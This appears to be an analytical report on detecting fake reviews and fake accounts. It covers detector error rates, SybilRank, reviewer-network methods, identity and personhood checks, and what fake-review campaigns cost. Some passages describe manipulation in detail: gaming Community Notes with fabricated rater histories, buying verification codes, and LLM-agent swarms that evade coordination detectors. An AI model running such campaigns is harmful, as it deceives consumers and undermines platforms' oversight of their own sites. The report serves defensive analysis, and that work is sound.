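A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false positive rate. If its scores for human and generated texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.976 that catches 95% of generated texts will also flag about 12% of human ones. On a site where 10% of reviews are generated, more than half of its flags would be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.993 and the same catch rate, the false positive rate falls to about 3%, and roughly three-quarters of the flags would be right. Real scores may not follow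 these curves, so a platform should measure the false positive rate directly on its own reviews.

The platform can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate. Suppose it checks flagged reviews against account records, and this second test confirms the flag for 80% of the generated reviews and 10% of the human ones. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, 760 generated reviews and 45 human ones would fail both tests and be removed, so about 94% of the removals would be correct. However, 240 of the 1,000 generated reviews would get through. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

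### Honest reviews written with AI

Even a perfect detector of generated text would not be a detector of fake reviews, because some generated reviews are honest and some fakes are handwritten. Suppose that 1,000 of a site's 10,000 reviews are fake, that AI wrote 30% of the fakes, and that 5% of honest customers used AI to write theirs:

| | AI wrote the text | A person wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
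| Fake review | 300 | 700 |
| Honest review | 450 | 8,550 |

A perfect text detector flags all 750 AI-written reviews in the first column. Only 40% of them are fake, and the detector misses 700 of the 1,000 fakes. If the share of honest customers using AI rises to 20%, the detector flags 2,100 reviews, and only 14% of them are fake. These numbers are invented, but they show how a detector can become less useful against fakes while still recognising AI text perfectly.

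The generated reviews in the Google collection started from summaries of real customers' experiences, much as an honest customer might give a chatbot notes and ask for a review. A detector that flags 99% of such texts would also flag that customer's review.

A search for machine-written text would miss fakes written by people, such as praise from refunded customers. However, Salminen and colleagues report that their detector, trained on GPT-2's reviews, also worked on handwritten fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues' program failed when they moved it from one kind of handwritten fake to another, so Salminen's result may not carry over to other kinds.

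Honest use of AI also makes new detectors harder to train. Schäfer and colleagues could be confident that people wrote their human reviews because those reviews were old. A researcher can't assume that a real customer wrote every word of a recent review. Relying on old reviews is also risky, because people may write differently now, partly from reading so much AI text.

A platform's rules determine how it should respond to a review flagged as AI-written. Yelp bans AI-written text, so a correct flag there identifies a violation even if the customer was honest. If a site allows AI help, a correct flag doesn't show whether the reviewer ever used the product.

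## Tests of detection by account behaviour and connections

Besides a review's text, a platform can see when the account opened, what else it has rated, what device it uses and which other accounts behave like it. These records can expose handwritten fakes as well as generated ones, and rewriting the text doesn't change them.

### Signals in account records

Detection systems usually combine several weak clues. *NetSpam* (2017) scores reviews by how far the rating is from the product's average, how early the review appeared, whether its author posts in bursts, and some features of the text. Each clue can have an innocent explanation. A burst may follow a discount, and a lone one-star rating may come from the only customer who received a faulty item. When most of a product's reviews are fake, the honest reviewers look unusual. This may be common, since Gandhi and Hollenbeck estimated that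 fakes averaged 54% of the reviews of Amazon products whose sellers cheated.

Shared devices and internet addresses are another clue, because someone with a hundred accounts may run them all from one computer. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) mentions an earlier system, BotGraph, that found spammers' webmail accounts through the addresses they shared. But students in a dormitory may share an address too. Outside researchers usually can't see these records, so they mostly work with public data, such as who reviewed what and when.

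Public data can be enough to find groups of connected accounts. *ColluEagle* (2019) uses only the reviewer, product, date and star rating to search for accounts that review the same products in similar ways. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 equally popular products and two customers have each reviewed 20 of them. If they chose at random, they would have an average of 0.04 products in common. Two accounts with ten in common are probably connected, though the connection may just be a shared hobby.

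*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 normal ones, all checked by volunteers, on Renren, a Chinese social network that had 120 million users at the time. People accepted only 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of normal users' requests. The fakes also sent requests much faster, and their friends were rarely friends with each other. Simple cut-offs on these three measures caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts.

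Even at that error rate, a site of Renren's size would wrongly flag about 600,000 accounts. The version Renren deployed adjusted its cut-offs automatically and helped administrators ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

### How SybilRank spreads trust

A careful operator can send friend requests slowly, but it is harder to make strangers accept them. SybilRank, the method that Cao and colleagues designed for social networks, relies on this difficulty. It works in four steps:

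1. Staff check a small number of accounts by hand, and the program divides a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones.
2. Every account splits all its trust equally among its friends, and the program repeats this several times.
3. The program stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect the accounts at the bottom.

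In the example below, Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends with each other, and so are three fake accounts. Cat has also accepted a friend request from Fake 1. Ann starts with 140 units of trust.

| Account | Friends | Trust after four rounds | Trust per friend | Trust per friend in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 36.6 | 18.3 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 10 |
| Cat | 3 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 10 |
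| Fake 1 | 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Fake 2 | 2 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Fake 3 | 2 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 10 |

After four rounds, every real account ranks above every fake, because trust can reach the fakes only through Cat. If the program kept going, trust would even out at 10 units per friend and the ranking would be useless. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends matters because an operator can link fakes to each other at will. Fake 1 has almost as much total trust as Ben, but only because it has more friends.

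Unlike EigenTrust, the method for file-sharing networks, SybilRank doesn't return a share of trust to the trusted accounts in each round, because doing so would favour fake accounts that get close to them.

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how many fake accounts can outrank real users, assuming that real users are well connected and that fakes befriend them at random. The limit is proportional to *g* log(*n*), where *g* is the number of friendships between fakes and real users and *n* is the total number of accounts. It therefore doubles when those friendships double, but barely rises when more fakes are created.

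### What happened at Tuenti and Renren

Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, had 11 million users and employed 14 people full-time to look for fake accounts. They mostly checked accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those were fake.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a copy of Tuenti's whole friendship network from August 2011. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then checked 100 accounts from each successive group of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 appeared to be fake, as did about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share dropped to about 50% and then to about 10%. Tuenti's staff could check the lowest 200,000 in about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes. Finding that many from user reports would have taken about 10,300 hours.

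These figures show how many of the flagged accounts were fake, but not how many fakes were missed. Finding 180,000 fakes would mean catching 90% of them if Tuenti had 200,000, but only 9% if it had two million. Cao and colleagues estimated the total but could not publish it for confidentiality reasons. They also excluded very new accounts, which have few friends whether they are real or not.

The Renren study casts doubt on the assumption, made by earlier detection methods, that fake accounts form tight clusters. Yang and colleagues examined about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren had banned, and at least 70% had no link to another fake (the paper gives both "over 70%" and 80%). The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with normal users. The links between fakes seemed accidental, because the operators' software sought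 out popular users and some of those were other fakes.

Cao and colleagues replied that SybilRank requires fake accounts only to have few friendships with real users, not to cluster together. But the fakes in Renren's largest group averaged about 155 such friendships, so they don't fit that assumption either. Tuenti also made fake accounts harder to create by letting people join only by invitation.

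Part of the disagreement may come from how each team found its fakes. Renren's new detector flagged accounts whose friends weren't friends with each other, so it was more likely to find fakes that were not in clusters. SybilRank finds fakes with few friends among real users, and 80% of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti had no more than ten friends in total.

A later test at Tuenti suggests SybilRank's success did not last or did not extend far up the list. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro, a method that also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower in at least part of that test.

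Other methods use more information. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes SybilWalk, which starts from known fakes as well as known real accounts. Facebook's SybilEdge uses how people respond to an account's friend requests. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), SybilEdge achieved an AUROC above 0.9 for new users who had sent only a few requests, the kind of account that Cao and colleagues left out.

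### Scoring networks of reviewers and products

Most review sites have few friendships to trace, but they have a network of reviewers and products. *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* (2016) describes FraudEagle, which uses this network to estimate how likely each reviewer is to be dishonest and each product to be bad. It repeatedly updates each set of estimates from the other.

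Suppose a product is almost certainly bad. Honest reviewers praise bad products 10% of the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time. If 10% of reviewers are dishonest, someone who praises this product has a 50% chance of being dishonest, and someone who praises two such products has a 90% chance. The program then gives these people's praise less weight, which may expose other bad products and cast suspicion on the reviewers who praised those, though a mistake can spread in the same way.

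SpEagle, which Rayana and Akoglu introduced in 2015, adds clues such as timing and text. For example, it might give a reviewer who posts in bursts a 30% starting chance of being dishonest, and praising one bad product would then raise that chance to 79%. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) reports that SpEagle performed significantly better than FraudEagle.

### Finding sellers through the reviewers they share

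Researchers have often tested such systems against labels that may be wrong, such as those from Yelp's filter. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) had better labels in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*. Research assistants had seen the sellers of roughly 1,500 Amazon products recruiting reviewers on Facebook, and the study compared these products with 2,714 competing products.

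The researchers linked two products if the same person had reviewed both. Ordinary products draw reviewers from millions of customers, while sellers who buy reviews rely on a much smaller pool. Their products should therefore share more reviewers and form clusters. The researchers trained separate programs on different kinds of evidence, using 80% of the products, and tested them on the rest:

| Evidence | AUROC | Fake-review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
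|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything combined | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Shared reviewers were the best single kind of evidence by a small margin. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with shared reviewers and 81.1% with metadata, a difference of about eight products in a test of about 840.

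The stronger argument for using shared reviewers to detect fake reviews is that they are hard to hide. A seller can ask reviewers to wait a week or change their wording, but finding new ones is more difficult. If 100 products need 40 fake reviews each, 100 reviewers can write them all, while avoiding any overlap would take 4,000.

The error rates are too high for automatic punishment. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews. If only 10% had, fewer than half of the combined program's flags would be correct. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, since competing sellers could have bought reviews without the assistants noticing.

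He and colleagues then used a program to group all 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, without giving it data on which products had bought reviews. Two of the 20 groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those suspected of buying reviews. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the suspicions came from the researchers' earlier program, which used the same network measures.

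*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses only public data against independent observations of recruitment schemes. The method flagged 92.2% of the reviewers whom observers had seen taking part. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 involved products that observers had seen in the Facebook groups. The 92.2% figure doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method would also flag.

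Overgoor and colleagues estimate that nearly a fifth of the five-star reviews in a 2023 collection from Amazon fit a pattern that strongly suggested the reviewers had been recruited. For verified purchases, the share was about an eighth. Because these estimates are based on suspicious patterns, they may include some honest customers' reviews.

### Weighting votes instead of deleting them

He and colleagues suggest that Amazon should move suspected sellers down its search results instead of banning them. A wrongful ban is harmful, and banning suspects would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors. Platforms can similarly limit the influence of suspicious votes without deciding which are fake.

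Community Notes, on the social network X, limits the influence of people who always agree with each other. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core formula:

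predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* reflects how favourable ratings are in general, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last two terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale that the program learns from past ratings. This scale typically matches political leaning. A note needs an *i*ₙ above about 0.40 to appear.

Suppose every rater at −0.5 on the scale finds a note helpful and every rater at +0.5 finds it unhelpful. A straight line through these ratings has a height of 0.5 at the centre of the scale. Subtracting 0.17 each for *μ* and *i*ᵤ leaves an *i*ₙ of 0.16, so the note stays hidden. In this simplified version, another 9,000 approving accounts at −0.5 would not change the result. If 80% of each side finds the note helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.46 and the note appears.

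Community Notes positions an account entirely by its rating history, so one person can build accounts that appear to disagree. In a simulation with real Community Notes data, Selvam and colleagues gave 100 accounts histories of 100 ratings each, and the accounts ended up spread across most of the scale. Among recent notes scoring below the median, they calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings from such accounts would push 7% over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach more extreme positions. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be promoted with so few ratings.

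Promoting one note would cost an estimated $30.50, including $30 for ten phone lines. This estimate excludes the work of building the accounts' rating histories. At the paper's price of five cents per rating, that work would add $50 for ten accounts, unless software did it.

The calculation covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, and it requires helpful ratings from both sides. Because of this research, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it had requested from volunteers. If this score differs too much from the original, the note stays hidden. An attacker whose accounts each had a 1% chance of selection would need about 100 times as many accounts, which raises the estimated cost to about $3,000. That figure comes from the cost formula, not from observing real attackers. Several of the researchers work on Community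 Notes.

Coordinated raters can also hide good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down every helpful note that favoured one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, X's program hid all the helpful notes they targeted and treated other notes normally. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes, as few as 5% could hide nearly all the targeted notes. The program removes raters who often disagree with its final verdicts, but a large enough group can change the verdicts.

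These percentages apply to suppressing a whole category of notes. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data Truong and colleagues used, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. The two studies are compatible because influencing a single note takes far fewer accounts than suppressing a whole category. Both studies mainly tested the older scoring model. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

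### What AI-run accounts change

AI can cheaply write a long and varied posting history for an account, but it doesn't make the account any older or supply a phone number. At Selvam and colleagues' price, a phone line for one account costs $36 a year.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) forecasts groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and win followers over long periods. By varying their posts, they could evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar activity. If they also befriended real users, they would undermine SybilRank's assumption that fake accounts have few links to real ones. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

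The part of this forecast about varied posting has some experimental support. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added AI-written campaigns to real data from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service, so they knew exactly which messages were planted. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or dropped the links. A detector that compared meanings found loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones. It also produced more false positives for some political perspectives than for others.

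Detectors did better in other tests, but against easier targets. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined text with account behaviour and classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one collection and 97.50% in another. The second collection comes from a simulation. The first combines real AI-driven accounts from 2023 with human accounts from older collections, some dating from 2017 to 2019. The detector's inputs include the date each account opened, so in the first collection it may have learned partly to separate old accounts from new ones.

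Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained bot-detection programs on 2,432 older Twitter accounts. The program using only account details, such as age and follower numbers, had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for the one using only text. Rewriting the bots' posts made the text-based program worse and left the account-based one essentially unchanged, but Katyal changed only the text, so the account details could not have become less useful. The bots were also nearly 1,000 days younger than the human accounts on average, and Katyal accepts that patient operators with older accounts would defeat signals based on age.

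AI agents may leave new traces when they cooperate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents, ten of which had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. When these ten learned who their teammates were, they formed denser networks, wrote more similar posts and shared the same content more often. They coordinated almost as closely as agents that held regular planning sessions. A detector could look for these patterns, but agents that also had to avoid being caught might behave differently.

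## What identity checks cost to pass

Account records mostly expose fake accounts that have already started posting. A platform can also make accounts harder to open by asking each new user for something one person can't easily supply many times, such as a phone number, a purchase, a fee, a passport or an eye scan. How well this works depends on how much an attacker has to pay to pass the check.

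### The market in phone numbers

Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone. Vendors receive these codes on "farms" of thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers and openly sell them. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) created the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a public record of the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

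The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index uses four or five of the larger vendors at a time, out of 17 its team found. According to its *Methodology*, a program collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of platform and country, then averages the prices, weighted by stock. If one vendor has 900 codes at 5 cents and another has 100 at 55 cents, the index shows 10 cents.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

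| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The figure for Meta probably refers to Facebook, since Instagram has its own.

Verification codes are cheap because one SIM card can verify an account on each of hundreds of platforms. If a card costs $20 and the vendor sells 200 codes from it, each code has to bring in only 10 cents to cover the card. Codes cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID, which makes it harder to stock a SIM farm.

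The high price of Japanese phone numbers protects a platform only if fake accounts need to look Japanese. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. It found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about American politics was opened with a Russian number. Review sites don't usually show reviewers' phone numbers either, so an attacker can buy verification codes from whichever country is cheapest. A site could insist on local numbers, but that would turn away some tourists and recent immigrants.

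An account can cost more than the listed price of a code, because some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms block because they often carry data identifying them as business lines. If the buyer also pays for failed attempts, a 12-cent code works out at 57 cents per account at a 21% success rate and 13 cents at 90%.

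Prices also don't show how many of these accounts survive. If platforms closed half of them before they posted anything, the cost per useful account would double, to $1.14 or 27 cents. Prices don't show what buyers do with the accounts either. Some may write fake reviews, while others inflate follower counts, run scams or want to keep their own number private. The index's stock figures count codes for sale, not accounts in use.

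A change in price is also hard to interpret. The index is meant to show which platforms are best at fighting manipulation, and better defences should make codes more expensive. But the election results suggest that prices also rise when more people want fake accounts. The stock figures don't settle which explanation is right, because a vendor can run out of stock after either a crackdown or a surge in demand.

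New laws may provide a clearer test. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia has banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian numbers, although those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Both measures came too late to affect the averages in the table much.

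For honest users, the main drawback of this check is the loss of privacy, because most people give the same number to every site. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that such identifiers make people easier to track but are not scarce enough to prove that two accounts belong to different people.

### Requiring a purchase

An attacker pays for a phone check only once per account. If the account then reviews 50 products, a 12-cent code costs about a quarter of a cent per review. If a site accepts reviews only from buyers, the attacker has to make 50 purchases to post those 50 reviews.

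Refunded customers pass this check, but the check still makes each review expensive for the seller. In the earlier example of a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller loses $19.37 on each review from a refunded customer.

A seller that places the orders through accounts it controls may pay less, because it gets the product back. In the same example, it would lose mainly the tax and Amazon's commission, or about $4 per review plus postage. But the seller would need payment cards and delivery addresses that don't look connected, because the platform can see both.

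The cost of passing a purchase check also depends on the product. It is low for a phone case and high for a vacuum cleaner, and it is higher still for anyone attacking a competitor. Companies that collect votes on AI answers have no purchase to check, but they could give more weight to votes from paying subscribers.

The verified-purchase mark seems to help only moderately. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that the share of five-star Amazon reviews that looked recruited was about a third lower among verified purchases than overall.

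A site that requires a purchase record shuts out honest people who received the item as a gift or bought it elsewhere. It also ties people's opinions to their payment details, which matters more for a review of a clinic than for one of a kettle.

A purchase requirement can even make fake reviews more powerful, because it leaves fewer honest reviews to outweigh. Suppose a product has 40 honest reviews averaging 4.0 stars. A seller would need 40 five-star fakes to raise the average to 4.5. If the requirement kept out half the honest reviews and their average stayed the same, 20 fakes would be enough. A site can avoid some of this loss by accepting all reviews and giving verified ones more weight, but people who bought nothing would still have some influence on the rating.

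### Fees and deposits

A platform can charge for accounts directly, which is the simplest form of the entry dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. At $5 per account, 40 accounts cost $200. Elon Musk said that one reason for introducing a paid subscription on Twitter, now X, was to raise costs for bot operators.

An account fee costs honest reviewers more per review because they post rarely. With a $5 fee, someone who writes one review a year would pay $5 for it, while a fake account that writes 50 would pay 10 cents for each. Adler and colleagues add that fees don't stop abuse that is profitable enough. Some sites only check that a user has a valid payment card, without charging it. This costs honest cardholders nothing, but people without cards can't pass, and attackers can use virtual card numbers.

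A deposit costs honest users less than a fee because they get it back if they behave. How much it costs attackers depends on the share of fake accounts the site catches. Suppose an attacker opens 40 fake accounts and pays a $10 deposit on each. The attacker loses $240 if the site catches 60% of them, but only $20 if it catches 5%. Honest users lose the deposit only if the site wrongly flags them, so a false positive rate of 1% costs each of them 10 cents on average.

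A deposit therefore deters fake accounts only as well as the platform detects them. It also shuts out people who can't spare $10 and gives the platform a financial reason to correct its mistakes slowly.

### Identity documents

Some platforms ask for a photograph of a passport or driving licence and compare it with a selfie or video call. This should be much harder to pass 40 times than a phone check. However, Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a licence, and that fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Checking the details against official records catches some forgeries, but the American service that does this for driving licences does not compare the applicant's face with the photo on file.

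A live video call used to be good evidence that the applicant was present. Official US guidance suggested asking applicants to turn their heads or answer questions. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could increasingly imitate a live person on video, and recommended that standards bodies reconsider how much they trust these calls.

Even a perfect identity check fails if someone passes it honestly and then lets another person use the account. The University of Cambridge describes smaller vendors who resell existing accounts, or create accounts by hand and build them up before selling them. For an attacker, renting an account has an advantage over forging an identity because everything the platform examines is real, often including a history of ordinary activity.

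Reviewers in the Facebook refund groups got a free product and occasionally another $5 to $10, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to get one review from a real person's account. This isn't a market price for renting a login, because the reviewers kept control of their accounts and the product was part of their pay. But it suggests that an identity check won't add much to the cost of hiring them.

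Honest users can't pass a document check if they have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have none. Everyone else has to reveal who they are and trust the site to keep the records safe, even though the site only needs to confirm that they aren't running many accounts.

Companies that run these checks have also had legal problems. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Yoti withdrew the app after Spain's data-protection agency fined the company €950,000 over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates. A court appeal might bring it back to the app stores.

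### One credential per person

Proof of personhood tries to establish that an account belongs to one real person without revealing who that is. Adler and colleagues propose doing this with personhood credentials, which work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person and has not enrolled before. The check includes something offline, such as a visit in person or a passport that once required one.
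2. The issuer gives the applicant a single digital credential, which they can keep on their phone.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever this person returns, but differs from the one that any other site receives.

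In a common design for the last step, the phone combines a secret number with the site's name and scrambles them in a way that nobody can reverse. The same secret and site always give the same result, so a customer might always be A7 to a shop and K3 to a forum. Even if the shop, the forum and the issuer pool their records, they can't use the credential to match A7 to K3.

The shop can still see that A7 already has an account, so it can refuse to open a second. If it bans A7, that person can't come back under a new name, which prevents whitewashing as long as they can't get another credential. A wrongful ban also becomes more serious, because an honest user can't start again either.

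Adler and colleagues base the scheme on their claim that AI can't appear in person or break strong cryptography. The claim about appearing in person is hard to dispute. Whether AI can break the cryptography depends on the method used, and issuers will have to keep testing that method as AI gets better at finding weaknesses.

The paper argues for several issuers, each giving one credential per person. With only one issuer, whoever runs it could shut people out of much of the internet, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. But with more issuers, each person can get more accounts. If a review site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, an attacker needs only eight people to post 40 reviews.

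People with valid credentials may be willing to sell the use of them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a credential can unlock any number of accounts on a site, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. A limit of one account per person makes this less efficient, because each person has only one account to lend. Credentials can also expire or require holders to prove their identity again periodically.

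Thieves have less reason to steal a credential if its holder can quickly cancel and replace it, but if replacement is too easy, people can collect extra credentials by reporting theirs lost. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, so sites have to trust audits of the issuer.

Passing a personhood check doesn't show that a reviewer has used the product. A customer who is refunded for posting a review is a real person with one account and would pass. A credential also doesn't show who wrote the review, because its holder can let an AI system run the account. Personhood checks limit how many accounts one person can have, so they defend directly against Sybil attacks but only weakly against paid reviews.

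### World ID's scale and legal troubles

The largest proof-of-personhood system is World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, but the paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how people get a World ID. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and the project then issues the ID. It has also rewarded enrolment with its own cryptocurrency, WLD.

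World ID's membership figures include many people who have never had their eyes scanned by an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported in 2025 that only 12.35 million of about 26 million holders had a verified ID. By July 2026, more than 39 million people had joined and more than 18 million had visited an Orb, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in the project. Anyone who wants the proof of being human still has to visit one, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. A site that wants one account per person can therefore count only the members who have visited an Orb.

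That group is too small for most review sites. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has roughly 1.1 million users in North America, well under 1% of the population. If Orb verifications continued at their average pace between the 2025 and 2026 figures, World would need more than two centuries to reach its target of a billion users. Partnerships with Tinder and Zoom could speed this up, but Tools for Humanity told staff about layoffs in June 2026.

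Much of the project's legal trouble has come from WLD, the cryptocurrency that attracted people to it. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that it had used WLD to induce people to consent. The Philippines' privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October, calling the tokens "undue influence". In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had objected to the collection of face and iris images itself, calling it "unnecessary and excessive". Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also restricted the project.

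If an issuer stopped paying people, it would answer the Kenyan and Philippine objections but not Hong Kong's. It would also have to persuade people to visit an Orb only for access to websites, and few websites require that so far.

World has a partial answer to account rental. Its tool for Zoom, which became generally available to business customers in October 2026, compares three images: the one the Orb took, a live selfie and the face on the video call. Torpey reports that one check lasts 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. A review site that required a live selfie with each review would make it hard to sell a login. But the real owner could still accept $5 to take the selfie and post the review a seller wants, and many honest customers would probably give up when asked for a selfie.

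### The cost of 40 fake reviews

Suppose a seller wants 40 five-star reviews, each from a different account. The calculation below prices a phone check at 12 cents, the index's average for Amazon. A hired writer charges $1 per review, as in Ott and colleagues' 2011 study. A language model writes all 40 for two cents at OpenAI's March 2023 price.

On a site with a personhood check, the seller pays 40 people a $5 commission each to post from their own accounts. On a site that requires purchases, the seller pays the same commission and also refunds the $25 product, at a net cost of $19.37. The $5 is an assumption, set at the bottom of the range of commissions in the Facebook groups.

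| | Open site with a phone check | Open site with a personhood check | Site that requires a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone codes or commissions | $4.80 | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| Refunded products, net | none | none | $774.80 |
| Total with hired writing | $44.80 | $240.00 | $1,014.80 |
| Total with generated text | $4.82 | $200.02 | $974.82 |
| Saving from generated text | 89% | 17% | 4% |

The language model saves the same $39.98 each time. On the open site with a phone check, that was most of the budget. If the seller makes $8 on an ordinary sale, the campaign used to need six extra sales to break even and now needs one. On the site that requires purchases, the number falls from 127 to 122, and there is no saving if the refunded customers write their own reviews.

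Changing the assumptions affects the totals more than the pattern. If hired writers charged $5 per review, generated text would save 98% on the open site with a phone check and 17% on the site that requires purchases. If the product sold for $5 and its other costs shrank in proportion, the refunds would come to about $155 instead of $774.80, and generated text would save about 10% if writers charged $1 per review. If the open site accepted only Japanese numbers, the codes would cost $197.20 at that country's average price. This restriction would add nearly as much cost as the personhood check without requiring eye scans, but it would work only for a site whose honest users all have Japanese numbers.

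Losing reviews also costs a seller more when the barrier to posting is more expensive to pass. If moderators remove half of the seller's reviews, the 40 extra reviews it needs cost $4.82 on the open site with a phone check and $974.82 on the site that requires purchases, even with generated text.

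## Platform removal counts, undercover purchases and enforcement

The real cost of a fake review depends on whether it stays up. Platforms publish how many reviews they remove, while consumer groups and regulators publish examples of fakes that got through. Neither gives the total number of fakes, so the share that platforms catch is hard to estimate.

### What the platforms count

Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews as fake in 2024, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. That was 7.4% of the reviews it received, up from 6.1% in 2023. It removed 7.8 million in 2025, according to its annual results, *Profitability ahead of expectations* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 11% of submissions. Software made 90% of the removals in 2024 and 91% in 2025, and more than 200 specialists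 handle the complex cases.

Other large platforms count different things. Google blocked or removed over 292 million Maps reviews in 2025, up from 240 million in 2024 (Samantaray, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, 2026; Google, *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*). These figures include all reviews that broke Google's rules, not just fakes. Amazon reported blocking "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025 (*Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report*, 2026), a less precise figure than the "more than 275 million" it reported for 2024.

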